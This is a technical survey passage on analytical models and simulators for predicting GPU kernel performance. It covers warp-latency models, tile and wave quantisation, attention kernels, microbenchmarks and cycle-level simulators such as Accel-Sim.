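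A warp can issue its next instruction while a load is still in flight, as long as that instruction doesn't need the load's result. With two loads in flight per warp, the Maxwell chip needs 15 warps instead of 30 to fill its memory bandwidth. A training presentation from NVIDIA refers programmers to Volkov's talk and recommends trying to raise occupancy only when a kernel is limited by bandwidth and achieves much less than the peak bandwidth.

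High occupancy isn't always enough to reach peak bandwidth, either. In his thesis, Volkov timed a kernel that replaces each number in an array with its absolute value. If all the numbers are positive, the kernel only reads, and on four of his five chips it did not reach the peak bandwidth even at full occupancy. If they are all negative, each warp also writes a result. This doubles the warp's traffic but adds little to its time, so the kernel reached the same bandwidth at 47% to 63% occupancy.

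A kernel that read from random addresses reached its top speed at only 6% to 15% of full occupancy. That speed was very low because each warp load turned into 32 transactions.

Volkov's own model has two limits. For N warps on an SM,

warps finished per cycle ≈ min(N / time for one warp alone, throughput limit).

Adding two arrays on a Kepler-generation chip shows how the model works. A warp running alone takes at least 544 cycles, mostly for its loads. Memory bandwidth limits each SM to finishing 0.0445 warps per cycle. The two limits meet at 544 × 0.0445, or about 24 warps per SM, which is 38% occupancy on that chip. Measured speeds closely matched the model well below and well above that point, but were lower than predicted near it because the warps were already interfering with each other.

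### Where Volkov finds the earlier models wrong

Volkov tested other models on a kernel simple enough that its running time is easy to work out. Each warp repeats one load followed by a fixed number of additions, and every instruction needs the result of the one before.

With 32 additions per load, the Hong and Kim model overestimated performance by a factor of up to 2.1 when few warps were running. It counts the 4 cycles an addition takes to issue but leaves out the 24 cycles before the next addition can use its result. For one warp on that chip, the model gives 434 + 33 × 4 = 566 cycles per repetition, while the sequence actually takes at least 434 + 32 × 24 = 1,202.

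Three models published between 2010 and 2012 included this arithmetic latency but were still too optimistic by factors of 1.7 to 2.0. Volkov attributes the error to counting warps as if they were instructions. Given ten warps, such a model may calculate the arithmetic speed as if ten additions were in flight and the memory speed as if ten loads were. But in this kernel each warp waits for only one instruction at a time, so the ten warps are divided between additions and loads.

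This leads to the unexpected prediction that a kernel needs the most warps when it keeps both the arithmetic units and the memory busy. The Maxwell chip needs 24 warps to hide the latency of additions alone and 30 to hide that of loads alone, but it needs 24 + 30 = 54 at about 49 additions per load, where both are busy. Volkov found such a peak at intermediate intensities on all five chips, and none of the earlier models he examined predicted it.

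His model overestimated speed by a factor of at most 1.28 on four of the chips and 1.34 on the oldest. These results are strong evidence about the mechanism, but he designed the test kernel to isolate what his model describes. He tried the model on only a few realistic kernels, most of them very short. Confusing warps with instructions would also cause less error in a kernel with many independent instructions per warp, because one warp could have a load and an addition in flight together.

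### Interval analysis

The models so far use totals, such as the number of loads in a warp. Interval analysis, originally developed for CPUs, instead follows the instructions in order. *GPUMech* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2014) adapted it to GPUs.

First, a simulator that executes the GPU's instructions without modeling their timing records what every warp executes. A cache simulation estimates how often each load finds its data in a cache, which gives an average latency for that load. GPUMech then assigns each of a warp's instructions to the earliest cycle in which its inputs are ready. This divides the warp's execution into intervals, each a run of instructions issued one per cycle followed by a stall.

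Warps can take different paths through a program, so GPUMech has to choose a typical warp. It sorts the warps into two clusters by their number of instructions and their speed when running alone, then picks the warp nearest the centre of the larger cluster.

The next step estimates how well the other warps fill the stalls. Suppose an SM has four warps, each with three instructions followed by a six-cycle stall, so that one warp alone takes nine cycles. If the scheduler issues from the warps in turn, the first warp issues in cycles 1, 5 and 9 and then waits until cycle 15. Six of the other warps' nine instructions run between its own instructions and delay it instead of filling its stall. A naive model would place the other three warps entirely in the stall and predict that all four finish in nine cycles.

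GPUMech estimates the number of delaying instructions as

p × (number of warps − 1) × (instructions in the interval − 1),

where p is the share of cycles in which a lone warp issues an instruction. Here that is 3/9 × 3 × 2 = 2, for a total of 11 cycles. The estimate is lower than 15 because it allows for warps that are at different points in the program. However, 11 cycles is impossible for twelve instructions at one per cycle. Volkov found the same fault on a larger scale. For a kernel made only of additions, the formula predicted 341 additions per cycle on a Maxwell SM that has 128 arithmetic units.

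The last step adds delays from competition for memory. A cache can track only a limited number of outstanding misses, and later requests wait for a free slot. Requests also queue for memory bandwidth. For one kernel with many scattered writes, the model's error was 330% without either delay, 180% with the first and 35% with both.

Across 40 kernels, Huang and colleagues report that their model's average error is 13.2% when the scheduler rotates among warps and 14.0% when it stays with one warp until that warp stalls. An older approach based on probabilities had errors of 62.9% and 65.3%. They measured these errors against a detailed simulator, so the figures don't include any difference between it and a real chip.

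Volkov also found cases where GPUMech predicted negative running times. Its formula for the bandwidth queue divides by one minus the share of bandwidth in use, and the estimate of that share can exceed one. GPUMech predicted −89 cycles per instruction for reads of every second number in an array on a 2010 chip.

Later models of this type extended the method to other programs and chips. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* describes MDM as a model of scattered memory access, GCoM as a detailed model of the SM for chips of the A100's generation, and AMALI as a model for running language models. MDM covers programs that miss the cache so often that it runs out of slots and stops accepting requests. More warps can't hide the wait then, because their requests can't get through.

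GCoM's accuracy depends heavily on the hardware configuration. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GCoM's predictions with the measured running times of 50 kernels on a version of the H100 with 114 SMs. The mean absolute percentage error was 43% with all the SMs in use and 82% with only 16. The paper also proposes a competing model.

### What the models need as input

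More detailed models need more information about the kernel, and some of it is available only after running or simulating the program.

| Model | Information about the kernel | Information about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and Kim | Instruction counts, thread block size, pattern of memory access | Clock, bandwidth, memory latency, gap between memory instructions |
| Volkov | The instructions in order and which ones depend on each other | Latency and throughput of each type of instruction |
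| GPUMech | A record of every warp's instructions and memory addresses | Instruction latencies, cache sizes, number of miss slots, bandwidth |

An engineer can apply the Hong and Kim model to compiled code without running it. GPUMech was 97 times as fast as detailed simulation, excluding the time to record the instructions, which both methods needed. NVIDIA doesn't publish most of the latencies, so someone has to measure them on a real chip.

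### Asynchronous copies and specialised warps

All of these models describe a warp that requests data, waits, and receives it in its registers. In matrix kernels on recent NVIDIA chips, a single thread can instead instruct a copying unit to move a whole block of data from main memory into shared memory. The copy is asynchronous, so the warps continue with other work and check a barrier when they need the data.

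This means the amount of data in flight no longer depends on the number of warps. In our matrix product, each step along the K dimension needs 48 KB of input. One copy of that size is about five to seven times the 6.8 to 9.3 KB per SM that we calculated with Little's law for latencies of 268 to 366 nanoseconds. The kernel can therefore use the full memory bandwidth at 12.5% occupancy. MWP counts warps, so it would greatly underestimate how much data the kernel has in flight.

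*Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* keeps Hong and Kim's comparison of arithmetic and memory time but applies it to each step of a matrix kernel on the B200. The copy time is a fixed latency plus the amount of data divided by the copying unit's bandwidth. The arithmetic time includes reading and writing the running totals in tensor memory. The step time is the longer of the arithmetic time and the unhidden part of the copy time, plus the time spent on barriers.

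The paper reports a mean error of 1.3% on 21 kernels, with most of the model's constants measured on the same chip. An important but less certain input is the share of copying time that arithmetic hides. The model assumes 85% to 95%, depending on how many steps' data the kernel loads in advance. The unhidden share therefore ranges from 5% to 15%, a threefold difference that matters most for kernels that copy a lot of data for little arithmetic.

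Many of these kernels also divide the work between specialised warps, with copying warps that only start copies and arithmetic warps that only run the matrix units. The Hong and Kim model assumes that every warp has the same mix of instructions, so it would have to average two very different programs. GPUMech would probably follow one of the arithmetic warps, since they are usually the larger group, and treat the copying warps as outliers. But an arithmetic warp stalls at barriers until the copied data arrives, and GPUMech doesn't model waiting at barriers.

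## How splitting work into tiles sets the speed

Warp models work poorly for kernels that copy whole blocks of data at once. In these kernels, every thread block follows the same steps to compute one tile of the output matrix. The tile's shape determines how many bytes an SM loads for its arithmetic and how evenly the work spreads over the chip. Some newer performance models therefore use the tile as their unit instead of the warp.

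### Tile size and arithmetic intensity

Suppose a thread block computes a tile with m rows and n columns and moves along the K dimension k entries at a time. At each step it loads an m × k slice of A and a k × n slice of B, which take up 2k(m + n) bytes in FP16, and performs 2mnk FLOP. Dividing one by the other gives

FLOP per byte loaded = m × n / (m + n).

The step length k cancels out of the intensity. For a square tile, the intensity is half the side, so doubling the side halves the bytes loaded for the same arithmetic.

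Most of these bytes come from the L2 cache. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) lists the H100's L2 bandwidth as 12 trillion bytes per second, which puts the L2 ridge point at about 82 FLOP per byte.

| Tile | FLOP per byte loaded | Highest utilisation the L2 cache allows | Size of the running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 32 | 39% | 16 KB |
| 128 × 64 | 43 | 52% | 32 KB |
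| 128 × 128 | 64 | 78% | 64 KB |
| 256 × 128 | 85 | 100% | 128 KB |
| 256 × 256 | 128 | 100% | 256 KB |

NVIDIA's matrix guide ranks the tiles in its own library in the same order, with 256 × 128 as the most efficient and 64 × 64 as the least.

An intensity of 85 is still far below the H100's ridge point for HBM, which is 295. The kernel can only approach peak throughput if SMs working on neighbouring tiles share their input through the L2 cache. Swann, Osama and colleagues (2025), in *tritonBLAS*, estimate how much they share. If the chip works on a group of r × c tiles at the same time, the tiles in a row need the same slice of A and the tiles in a column need the same slice of B, so

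share of loads that reach HBM = (r × m + c × n) / (r × c × (m + n)).

For our product of side 8,192, a group of 8 × 16 tiles covers a square of C, and only one load in twelve reaches HBM. This reduces the input read from HBM from 12.9 GB to 1.1 GB, which takes 0.32 milliseconds. A group of 2 × 64 tiles contains the same number of tiles but covers a long strip, which doubles the HBM traffic. Programmers therefore often change the order in which the chip works through the tiles, a technique called swizzling.

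### Why tiles can't keep growing

The running totals of a 256 × 256 tile would fill all 256 KB of an SM's registers. Shared memory also limits tile size. Thread blocks on an H100 can use 228 KB of it per SM, and each step of a 256 × 128 tile needs 48 KB of input, so the data for four steps fits at once. A larger tile leaves room for fewer steps, which makes it harder to load data before it is needed.

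Kernels that combine several operations reach these limits sooner. *The Art of Closed-Formula Defaults* (2026) derives tile sizes for an AMD GPU from its register and shared memory capacities, and finds the register limit much tighter for attention than for a plain matrix product. Attention chains two matrix products, so more intermediate results have to stay in registers at the same time.

Blackwell chips keep the running totals in tensor memory, which frees registers, but tensor memory is also limited. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes an attention kernel for the B200 that uses all of an SM's tensor memory and about 225 KB of its shared memory, so only one thread block fits on an SM at a time.

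### Padding and partly filled waves

Tile quantisation is the waste that occurs when the matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles. Tiles at the edge stick out beyond the matrix, but the hardware does the same arithmetic for them as for full ones. With ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up,

number of tiles = ⌈M/m⌉ × ⌈N/n⌉

padding efficiency = (M × N) / (number of tiles × m × n).

With tiles 128 columns wide, a matrix with 136 columns needs two tiles per row, and the second has only 8 useful columns. The multiplication takes as long as one with 256 columns, so the efficiency is 53%.

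Wave quantisation occurs when the tiles don't divide evenly among the SMs. A wave is one round in which every SM receives its share of thread blocks. If each SM holds one block at a time,

number of waves = ⌈number of tiles / number of SMs⌉

wave efficiency = number of tiles / (number of waves × number of SMs).

*From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) multiplies the roofline's peak throughput by this factor to calculate the arithmetic time on a chip with 20 cores. NVIDIA measured the effect on an A100, which has 108 SMs. A product with 2,304 rows and 1,536 columns divides into exactly 108 tiles of 256 × 128. Adding eight columns creates nine more tiles, which need a second wave and roughly double the running time. For the larger product, the formulas give a wave efficiency of 54% and a padding efficiency of 93%, for a combined efficiency of 50%.

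The same product can fit one chip well and another badly. This table shows the wave efficiency of square products with 256 × 128 tiles:

| Side | Tiles | A100 (108 SMs) | H100 (132 SMs) | B200 (148 SMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 128 | 59% | 97% | 86% |
| 3,072 | 288 | 89% | 73% | 97% |
| 8,192 | 2,048 | 99.8% | 97% | 99% |

Real kernels follow the wave formula closely only when there are few waves. *WaveTune* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed matrix products of many sizes on an H100. For the first three waves, the running time rose in steps, as the formula predicts, and a straight line through the data was off by more than 40% at the smallest sizes. With many waves, the straight line came within 2%. The last wave wastes at most one wave's time, which is a smaller share of the running time when there are more waves. Thread blocks also take slightly different times, and an SM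 starts its next block as soon as it finishes one, so the waves gradually overlap.

Smaller tiles reduce the waste but load more data. In an example from *Stream-K* (Osama, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), nine 128 × 128 tiles on a chip with four SMs take three waves, for an efficiency of 75%. Cutting each tile in half raises the efficiency to 90% but lowers the intensity from 64 to 43 FLOP per byte. The Stream-K method instead gives every SM an equal number of steps along K, even if an SM has to stop partway through a tile. SMs that share a tile then sum their partial results, which adds some memory traffic.

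On an A100, Stream-K was up to 14 times as fast as an ordinary kernel with the same tile size. Wave quantisation can't waste more than half the chip when there are at least as many tiles as SMs, so the largest gains must come mainly from matrix products with far fewer tiles than SMs.

### An attention kernel on 78 SMs

Attention kernels also divide their work into tiles. Wang and colleagues profiled a FlashAttention-3 kernel with UnitSight, their tool that reports counts for each SM. The kernel was generating text for 16 users, with 8,192 tokens of context each, on NVIDIA's H20, which has 78 SMs. It had 128 tiles, so 50 SMs processed two tiles and 28 processed one. The wave efficiency was 128/156, or 82%.

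Splitting each user's stored keys and values into three parts triples the number of tiles to 384 and makes each a third as long. The SMs then need five short rounds instead of two long ones, with an efficiency of 98%. This should cut the time by a sixth, from 359 microseconds to 299. The measured time was 319 microseconds, a saving of about two thirds of what was expected. Merging the partial results probably accounts for some of the difference.

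An SM with two thread blocks can take less than twice as long as an SM with one. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, a matrix kernel had 114 thread blocks on 64 SMs of an H100, and the 50 SMs with two blocks were busy 1.8 times as long as the 14 with one.

### Choosing a tile with one maximum

Swann and colleagues combined intensity, cache sharing and waves in a formula that chooses tiles for matrix products on AMD GPUs:

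time = number of waves × (start + number of steps × max(arithmetic time, memory time) + end).

The start is the time for the first load, before any arithmetic can begin, and the end is the time to write the finished tile. The number of steps is one less than the number of slices along K, because the first load counts as the start. On 150,000 matrix shapes on AMD's MI300X, tiles chosen with the formula averaged 94.7% of the best tile's speed. Choosing a tile with the formula took less than 0.1 milliseconds, while testing 75 candidates on the GPU took from 12 seconds to 23 minutes. Swann and colleagues designed the formula to rank tiles, not to predict exact running times.

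### FlashAttention-3 and its several bottlenecks

Attention uses both matrix products and exponentials. One matrix product compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens to get scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights, which takes one exponential per score, and a second matrix product uses the weights to average the values. A single FlashAttention kernel does all of this tile by tile, so it never writes the scores to HBM.

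Shah and colleagues calculated how long the exponentials take on an H100. If each query has 128 numbers, each score takes 256 FLOP in the first matrix product and 256 in the second, so there are 512 FLOP of matrix work per exponential. The matrix units perform 989 trillion FLOP/s, but the special function units, which compute exponentials, perform only 3.9 trillion operations per second. The exponentials therefore take half as long as the matrix products, even though they are only 0.2% of the operations.

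If the matrix units sit idle during softmax, their utilisation can't exceed 67%. If the exponentials overlap completely with the matrix work, they add no time. In FlashAttention-3, one group of warps computes exponentials while another uses the matrix units, and each group also starts on the next tile's scores before it finishes the current tile. The full version reached 661 trillion FLOP/s. It dropped to 582 trillion without the overlap within groups, and to 570 trillion without specialised warps. All three versions do the same matrix arithmetic, so a roofline based on FLOP would give them the same compute limit.

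The balance also changes from chip to chip. For a tile of 256 queries and 128 keys on the B200, Stashuk and colleagues cite 2,048 cycles of matrix work, 2,048 cycles of exponentials and 1,536 cycles of shared memory traffic. On an H100, the same tile would need 4,096 cycles of matrix work and 2,048 of exponentials. The B200 doubled the speed of the matrix units but not of the exponentials, so the two now take equally long and speeding up only one would not help. The B300 halves the time for exponentials to 1,024 cycles, which leaves the matrix units as the main limit.

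According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA reports that its Rubin chip doubles matrix throughput per clock relative to Blackwell. Rubin also doubles the throughput of FP32 exponentials and quadruples that of 16-bit ones. The balance between exponential and matrix throughput would therefore be the same as on the B200 for FP32 exponentials and better for 16-bit ones.

### How TileSight predicts a running time

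*TILESIGHT* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that keeps a separate time for each resource. The model describes a kernel as a set of tile actions, such as loading a slice, multiplying two slices or computing exponentials.

For each action, TileSight calculates a list of times, called a resource vector, with entries for the matrix units, the ordinary arithmetic units, the special function units, each level of memory and the network between GPUs. In our matrix product on an H100, one step along K takes 1,024 cycles on the matrix units. The loads take 989 cycles at the available share of L2 bandwidth, and HBM takes about 295 cycles if one load in twelve reaches it. The matrix units therefore limit the speed, though they take only slightly longer than the L2 loads.

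Some actions have to wait for others. In attention, the kernel must load queries and keys before it can compute scores, and compute scores before it can start softmax. TileSight lists every order of actions that respects these dependencies. For one attention kernel with 11 actions, there are only 132 such orders out of almost 40 million. The model assumes that actions on the same resource take turns and actions on different resources overlap, so

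steady time per step = the largest, over all resources, of the summed times on that resource.

It then picks the order with the shortest predicted time. But the formula as printed gives the same steady time for every order, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. So the order can matter only in the start and end phases, or through details the formula leaves out.

The L2 and HBM entries depend on how often a load finds its data in the cache. TileSight infers this from the reuse distance D, the number of different blocks of data that the chip uses between two uses of the same block. A cache consists of sets with a fixed number of slots, s, and each block can go into only one set. The block is still there if fewer than s of the D other blocks have landed in its set:

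hit probability = Σ C(D, a) × pᵃ × (1 − p)^(D − a), for a from 0 to s − 1,

where C(D, a) is the number of ways to choose a blocks out of D, and p is one divided by the number of sets. For a cache that holds 1,600 blocks in sets of 16, the probability is 99% at a distance of 800, 47% at 1,600 and below 0.1% at 3,200.

Earlier cache models used the same idea for individual cache lines of 128 bytes. TileSight tracks whole tiles, such as 8 KB blocks, which leaves 64 times fewer items to follow. It also replaces the sum with a faster approximation based on the normal distribution. The printed formula for this approximation contains an absolute value, presumably a misprint, that would push the hit probability back towards 100% at very long distances.

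Finally, TileSight adds up the phases of the kernel:

time = start + max(N − d, 0) × steady time per step + end.

N is the number of steps, and d is the number of steps that the start and end phases cover. To get d, the model multiplies the number of steps whose data the kernel can hold at once by the number of thread blocks on each SM, then subtracts one. Our matrix product has 128 steps, with room for four steps' data and one thread block on each SM, so d is 3 and the steady phase has 125 steps. At 1,024 cycles each, those 125 steps take 70 microseconds.

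The same calculation then applies to the waves. Our product has 15 full waves and a last wave of 68 tiles. TileSight calculates the last wave separately because the 68 active SMs each get a larger share of the L2 and HBM bandwidth.

### Tests and limits

Mo and colleagues checked TileSight against NVIDIA's profiler for one run of FlashAttention-3 on an H100. The model predicted 5.73 milliseconds, and the run took 5.58. The profiler showed the matrix units busy 75% of the time and the special function units 39%, close to the two-to-one ratio that Shah and colleagues calculated. The matrix units were the busiest but still idle a quarter of the time, so an estimate based on them alone would have been about 4.2 milliseconds.

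The main test used 703 matrix products on four NVIDIA GPUs: the A100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. TileSight's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), averaged over the products on all four chips, was 12.35%. Mo and colleagues compared TileSight with the plain roofline, GenZ (a roofline-type tool for language models), the PipeWeave hybrid from the first section, and NeuSight, a learned predictor that they retrained on FP16 data. They also tested an AMD chip, the MI210.

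| Model | MAPE on four NVIDIA GPUs | MAPE on the MI210 |
|---|---|---|
| TileSight | 12.35% | 23.4% |
| PipeWeave | 21.97% | 25.5% |
| NeuSight, retrained | 32.95% | 26.4% |
| Roofline | 33.85% | 38.8% |
| GenZ | 34.89% | 40.4% |

NeuSight was slightly better than TileSight on the A100, which was in its training data. Mo and colleagues left out products for which the library used Stream-K, so the test doesn't show how well the model handles kernels that split tiles between SMs.

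In a separate test of 4,680 matrix kernels, the average error of the predicted L2 hit rate was between 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points on each of the four NVIDIA chips. The model can still be badly wrong for products with a very long K dimension. For one with 8,192 rows and columns and a K of 28,672, TileSight predicted a hit rate of 82% on the H200, but the measured rate was 43%, so about three times as many loads missed the L2 cache as predicted. The model assumes that all SMs move along K at the same pace, but they drift apart and need different slices at the same time, which no longer fit in the cache together.

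A performance model with a 12% error can be accurate enough for choosing between tiles. Mo and colleagues used TileSight to discard 95% of the candidate schedules for ten matrix products, and the best remaining schedule reached 99.66% of the top speed on average.

TileSight doesn't cover irregular memory access or programs whose execution path depends on their data. It also models throughput rather than latency, so it is a poor fit for attention with only a few users, where the kernel spends most of its time waiting.

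The model needs a detailed description of the kernel's schedule: the tile shape, the tile order, the dependencies between actions, where each intermediate result is stored, how many steps are loaded in advance, and the registers and shared memory each block uses. Programs in tile-based languages such as Triton and TileLang already contain most of this, but for other kernels someone has to enter it by hand. The MI210 results suggest how much the schedule matters. The AMD library gave Mo and colleagues no control over tile order, so TileSight ran with default cache settings, and its lead over PipeWeave shrank from almost ten percentage points to two.

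## Simulators, microbenchmarks and queueing models

Every model so far needs constants, many of which NVIDIA doesn't publish, such as the latency of a load. NVIDIA also keeps the workings of its native machine instructions private. AMD documents its instructions but often changes them between generations. Researchers outside these companies work out the missing details by running small test programs called microbenchmarks.

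### How a microbenchmark isolates one number

*Accel-Sim* (Khairy, Shen et al., 2020) measures the latency of the L1 cache with a single thread that follows a chain of addresses. Each entry of an array holds the address of the next entry, so the thread can't start a load until the previous one has returned. The program reads the chip's clock before and after 32,768 loads. Dividing the elapsed cycles by the number of loads gives the latency, which is 28 cycles on a V100. Independent loads would overlap, and the division would give the gap between loads instead. Bandwidth tests overlap loads on purpose, with many threads reading at once.

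Other tests reveal how a component is built. Huerta and Cruz (2025), in *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores*, placed two multiply-add instructions between two clock readings and varied only two of the instructions' register numbers. The sequence took five cycles if both numbers were odd, six if one was even and seven if both were even. This fits a design with two register banks, one for odd-numbered registers and one for even-numbered registers, each able to supply one register per cycle.

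Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, used a similar method on the L1 cache of an H20. They loaded an address, loaded others that compete for the same part of the cache, called a set, and then timed the original address again. It still loaded in 31 cycles after three competing loads, but a fourth evicted it, so each set has four slots. They also found that the L1 cache and shared memory hold 249 KB together, 7 KB less than the figure in NVIDIA's documentation.

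Both groups wrote these tests in machine instructions because a compiler could reorder the code and spoil the measurement. NVIDIA provides no tool for writing code this way, so they used an unofficial one.

### A model built from microbenchmarks

*Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* takes most of its constants for the B200 and AMD's MI300A from microbenchmarks. The researchers timed copies of different sizes to measure the latency of the B200's copying unit, which mostly determines the time for small copies, and its bandwidth, which matters most for large ones. The latency was 420 cycles. Separate tests gave 40 to 50 cycles for a barrier and 16 trillion bytes per second for reading tensor memory. On the MI300A, they increased the amount of data until it no longer fit in the 256 MB cache. In the resulting model, the cache serves every request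 until the data exceeds 205 MB, after which its hit rate falls.

The study tested the models on small kernels and on two suites of scientific programs, Rodinia and SPEChpc. The researchers then changed the hardware constants to those of two earlier-generation GPUs, the H200 and the MI250X. The table gives the mean errors. The 20% for Rodinia on the B200 is the average of the seven errors listed in the study.

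| Test | B200 | MI300A | H200 | MI250X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small kernels | 1.3% | 0.09% | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| Rodinia | 20% | 12.5% | 43.6% | 92.0% |
| SPEChpc | 9.6% | 1.3% | 555% | 59.3% |

The 0.09% error depends on correction factors that the researchers fitted to individual test cases. Without them, the error is about 5% to 8%. The B200's 1.3% error is hard to reconcile with the study's breakdown of 8.4% for memory-bound kernels, 5.4% for compute-bound ones and 7.9% for those in between, because an average can't be lower than all three. A safer estimate for both chips is 5% to 8%.

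The plain roofline had errors of more than 90% in this study, but it can be much more accurate for a large matrix product. Multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices took 4.10 milliseconds, and the study's model predicted 4.17. If the product was in FP16, the roofline's bound is 3.9 milliseconds, about 5% below the measured time.

The SPEChpc results depend on how the researchers counted each program's work. The error on the MI300A was 1.3% with counts from a profiler, which requires running the program first, and 92.5% with counts worked out from the source code. The second error was much higher because the compiled kernels did very different amounts of work than the source code implied, in one case about 1,000 times as many FLOP. The error on the H200 was 555% because the researchers reused the MI300A's description of the programs, which assumes a large, fast cache that the H200 doesn't have.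 The plain roofline did better on those programs, with an error of about 150%.

### What a simulator does in one cycle

Accel-Sim, the main academic cycle-level simulator of NVIDIA chips, usually works from a trace, a recording of the machine instructions that every warp executed on a real GPU. The trace includes each instruction's registers, active threads and memory addresses, so Accel-Sim can calculate how long the instructions take without redoing their arithmetic.

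For every SM, each simulated cycle includes these steps:

- Fetch the next instructions of a warp that has room for them in its buffer.
- Let each of the four schedulers find a warp whose next instruction has its inputs ready, and issue that instruction.
- Read the instruction's registers, with a delay if several of them are in the same bank.
- Move the instructions in the arithmetic units one step forward and write finished results to registers.
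- Combine the addresses of a warp's load into as few requests as possible, look them up in the L1 cache and send the misses towards the L2 cache.

The simulator also advances the requests in the on-chip network, the L2 cache and the memory channels. When a thread block ends, the SM receives another. The running time is the cycle in which the last block ends.

A simulator reproduces the delays from full queues and bank conflicts without needing a formula for them, but it takes a lot of computing. Accel-Sim processed 12,500 warp instructions per second in 2020, while a V100 can issue up to 489.6 billion per second. At that speed, simulating one millisecond of a V100 at its full issue rate would take almost 11 hours. Matrix kernels need less time because each instruction does more work. Even so, *HBFSim* (2026) lists more than five days on one thread to simulate a single run of a language model.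 Traces also take up space, and those for Khairy and colleagues' 140 workloads filled 6.2 TB before compression.

Researchers can save time by simulating only part of a workload or by modelling the hardware in less detail. In *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (2026), Pan, An and colleagues timed one of the 32 identical blocks of layers in a language model on a real H100 and multiplied by 32. The result was within 1% of the full model's time for processing a prompt and within 3.1% for generating text, so simulating one block should usually be enough. *Parallelizing a modern GPU simulator* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's in-house simulator ran 2.13 times as fast with a simplified on-chip network, and its error changed by less than 1%.

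### From GPGPU-Sim to Accel-Sim 2.0

GPGPU-Sim, the simulator on which Accel-Sim is based, modelled NVIDIA's Fermi chips, which were nine years old by 2018. Researchers commonly imitated newer chips by raising settings such as the number of SMs and the clock speed. In *Exploring Modern GPU Memory System Design Challenges through Accurate Modeling*, Khairy, Jain and colleagues (2018) found that this gave a mean error of 68% on a chip from Volta, the V100's generation. Rebuilding the simulator's memory system cut the error to 27%.

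The old model had also misled research on new designs. It showed a bottleneck at the L1 cache that Volta no longer had, so schemes for bypassing that cache looked more useful than they were. Reordering memory requests seemed to help little in the old model but brought a significant gain in the new one.

Accel-Sim added traces of machine instructions and had an error of 15% on a V100, compared with 94% for GPGPU-Sim on the same 80 workloads. Its error was 33% on deep learning kernels from NVIDIA's closed libraries. Microbenchmarks set most of its parameters. A tool sets the four that they couldn't isolate, including the order in which schedulers pick warps, by trying every combination and keeping the one that best matches the hardware.

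Huerta and Cruz argued that Accel-Sim's core still resembled a design from 2006. They found that in current NVIDIA chips, the compiler writes into each instruction how long the warp must wait before issuing its next one. If an addition takes four cycles and the next instruction needs its result, the compiler writes a four. When they set the number too low, the program gave wrong results, because the hardware doesn't check. Loads take an unpredictable time, so the hardware tracks them with six counters per warp instead.

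With these details, Huerta and Cruz reduced the mean error on an RTX A6000 from 32.2% to 14.0% over 143 benchmarks, and the worst error from 543% to 62%. Loading instructions before a warp needs them mattered most in their tests, and without it the error was 56.6%. They couldn't observe this prefetcher directly, so they chose the buffer size with the lowest error on the same benchmarks. The choice had little effect, as sizes of 8, 16 and 32 all gave errors below 15%.

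Their model covered the core in much more detail than the memory system. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report an error of 39.9% for Accel-Sim's newest core model on language model operations. Adding the cache structure they had measured reduced the average error across all their workloads and four GPUs from 31.7% to 22.2%.

The H100 caused a bigger problem because the older Accel-Sim didn't model its copying unit. To scale the simulator up to an H100, Pan and colleagues had to replace the copy instructions with ones that do nothing. Their new version, Accel-Sim 2.0, models the unit. A warp waiting for a copy checks a barrier repeatedly, and recording a trace slows the kernel down, so the trace contains more checks than a normal run would. Accel-Sim 2.0 therefore keeps one pass of this loop and determines during simulation how many times it repeats.

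| Simulator | Chip | Mean error | Warp instructions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPGPU-Sim 3, scaled up | V100 | 94% | about 3,000 |
| Accel-Sim (2020) | V100 | 15% | 12,500 |
| Accel-Sim, original core | RTX A6000 | 32.2% | not given |
| Accel-Sim with Huerta and Cruz's core | RTX A6000 | 14.0% | not given |
| Accel-Sim 1, scaled up | H100 | 36% to 46% | about 12,500 |
| Accel-Sim 2.0 | H100 | 13.5% | 27,500 |

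Accel-Sim 2.0 has an average error of 13.5% on the H100 and 8.9% on the B200. The H100 average covers groups of programs with errors from 2.3% for a speech recogniser to 21.6% for the language model Mixtral. It includes matrix kernels, which had an error of 21.2%, but the B200 average does not.

Each new model in the table had an error of about 15% on the chip its developers studied. The same approach was much less accurate on later chips until someone reverse-engineered those too.

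### Which stalls change with the hardware

NVIDIA often sells several GPUs with the same SM design but different numbers of SMs, cache sizes and memory bandwidths. An engineer choosing among many such configurations can't wait for a simulator to test each one. Wang and colleagues therefore designed ForeSight to profile a kernel once on a real GPU and predict its running time on other configurations.

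In the H100 test described earlier, GCoM's error rose from 43% to 82% as the number of SMs in use fell from 114 to 16. The error of Habitat, which scales a measured time by ratios of hardware specifications, rose from 1.1% to 42%. Habitat's low error with all 114 SMs was easy to achieve, because it only had to reproduce the measured time it started from.

A kernel that applies the SiLU activation function shows what went wrong. With 114 SMs, each instruction had an average of 3.5 cycles of fixed-latency stalls, such as waiting for an arithmetic result, and 11.8 cycles of queueing stalls in the memory system. With 16 SMs, the fixed stalls were almost the same, at 3.7 cycles, but the queueing stalls fell to 3.8 because fewer SMs were competing for memory. The kernel took 0.41 milliseconds. Habitat, which scales both kinds of stall together, predicted 0.27, while GCoM, which estimates both from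 formulas, predicted 0.89.

ForeSight keeps the fixed stalls from the profile and recalculates the queues separately for each hardware unit, because the load can be very uneven. When the SiLU kernel ran on 8 SMs in one half of the chip and 32 in the other, half of the L2 cache's 80 slices received 3.98 times as many requests as the other half.

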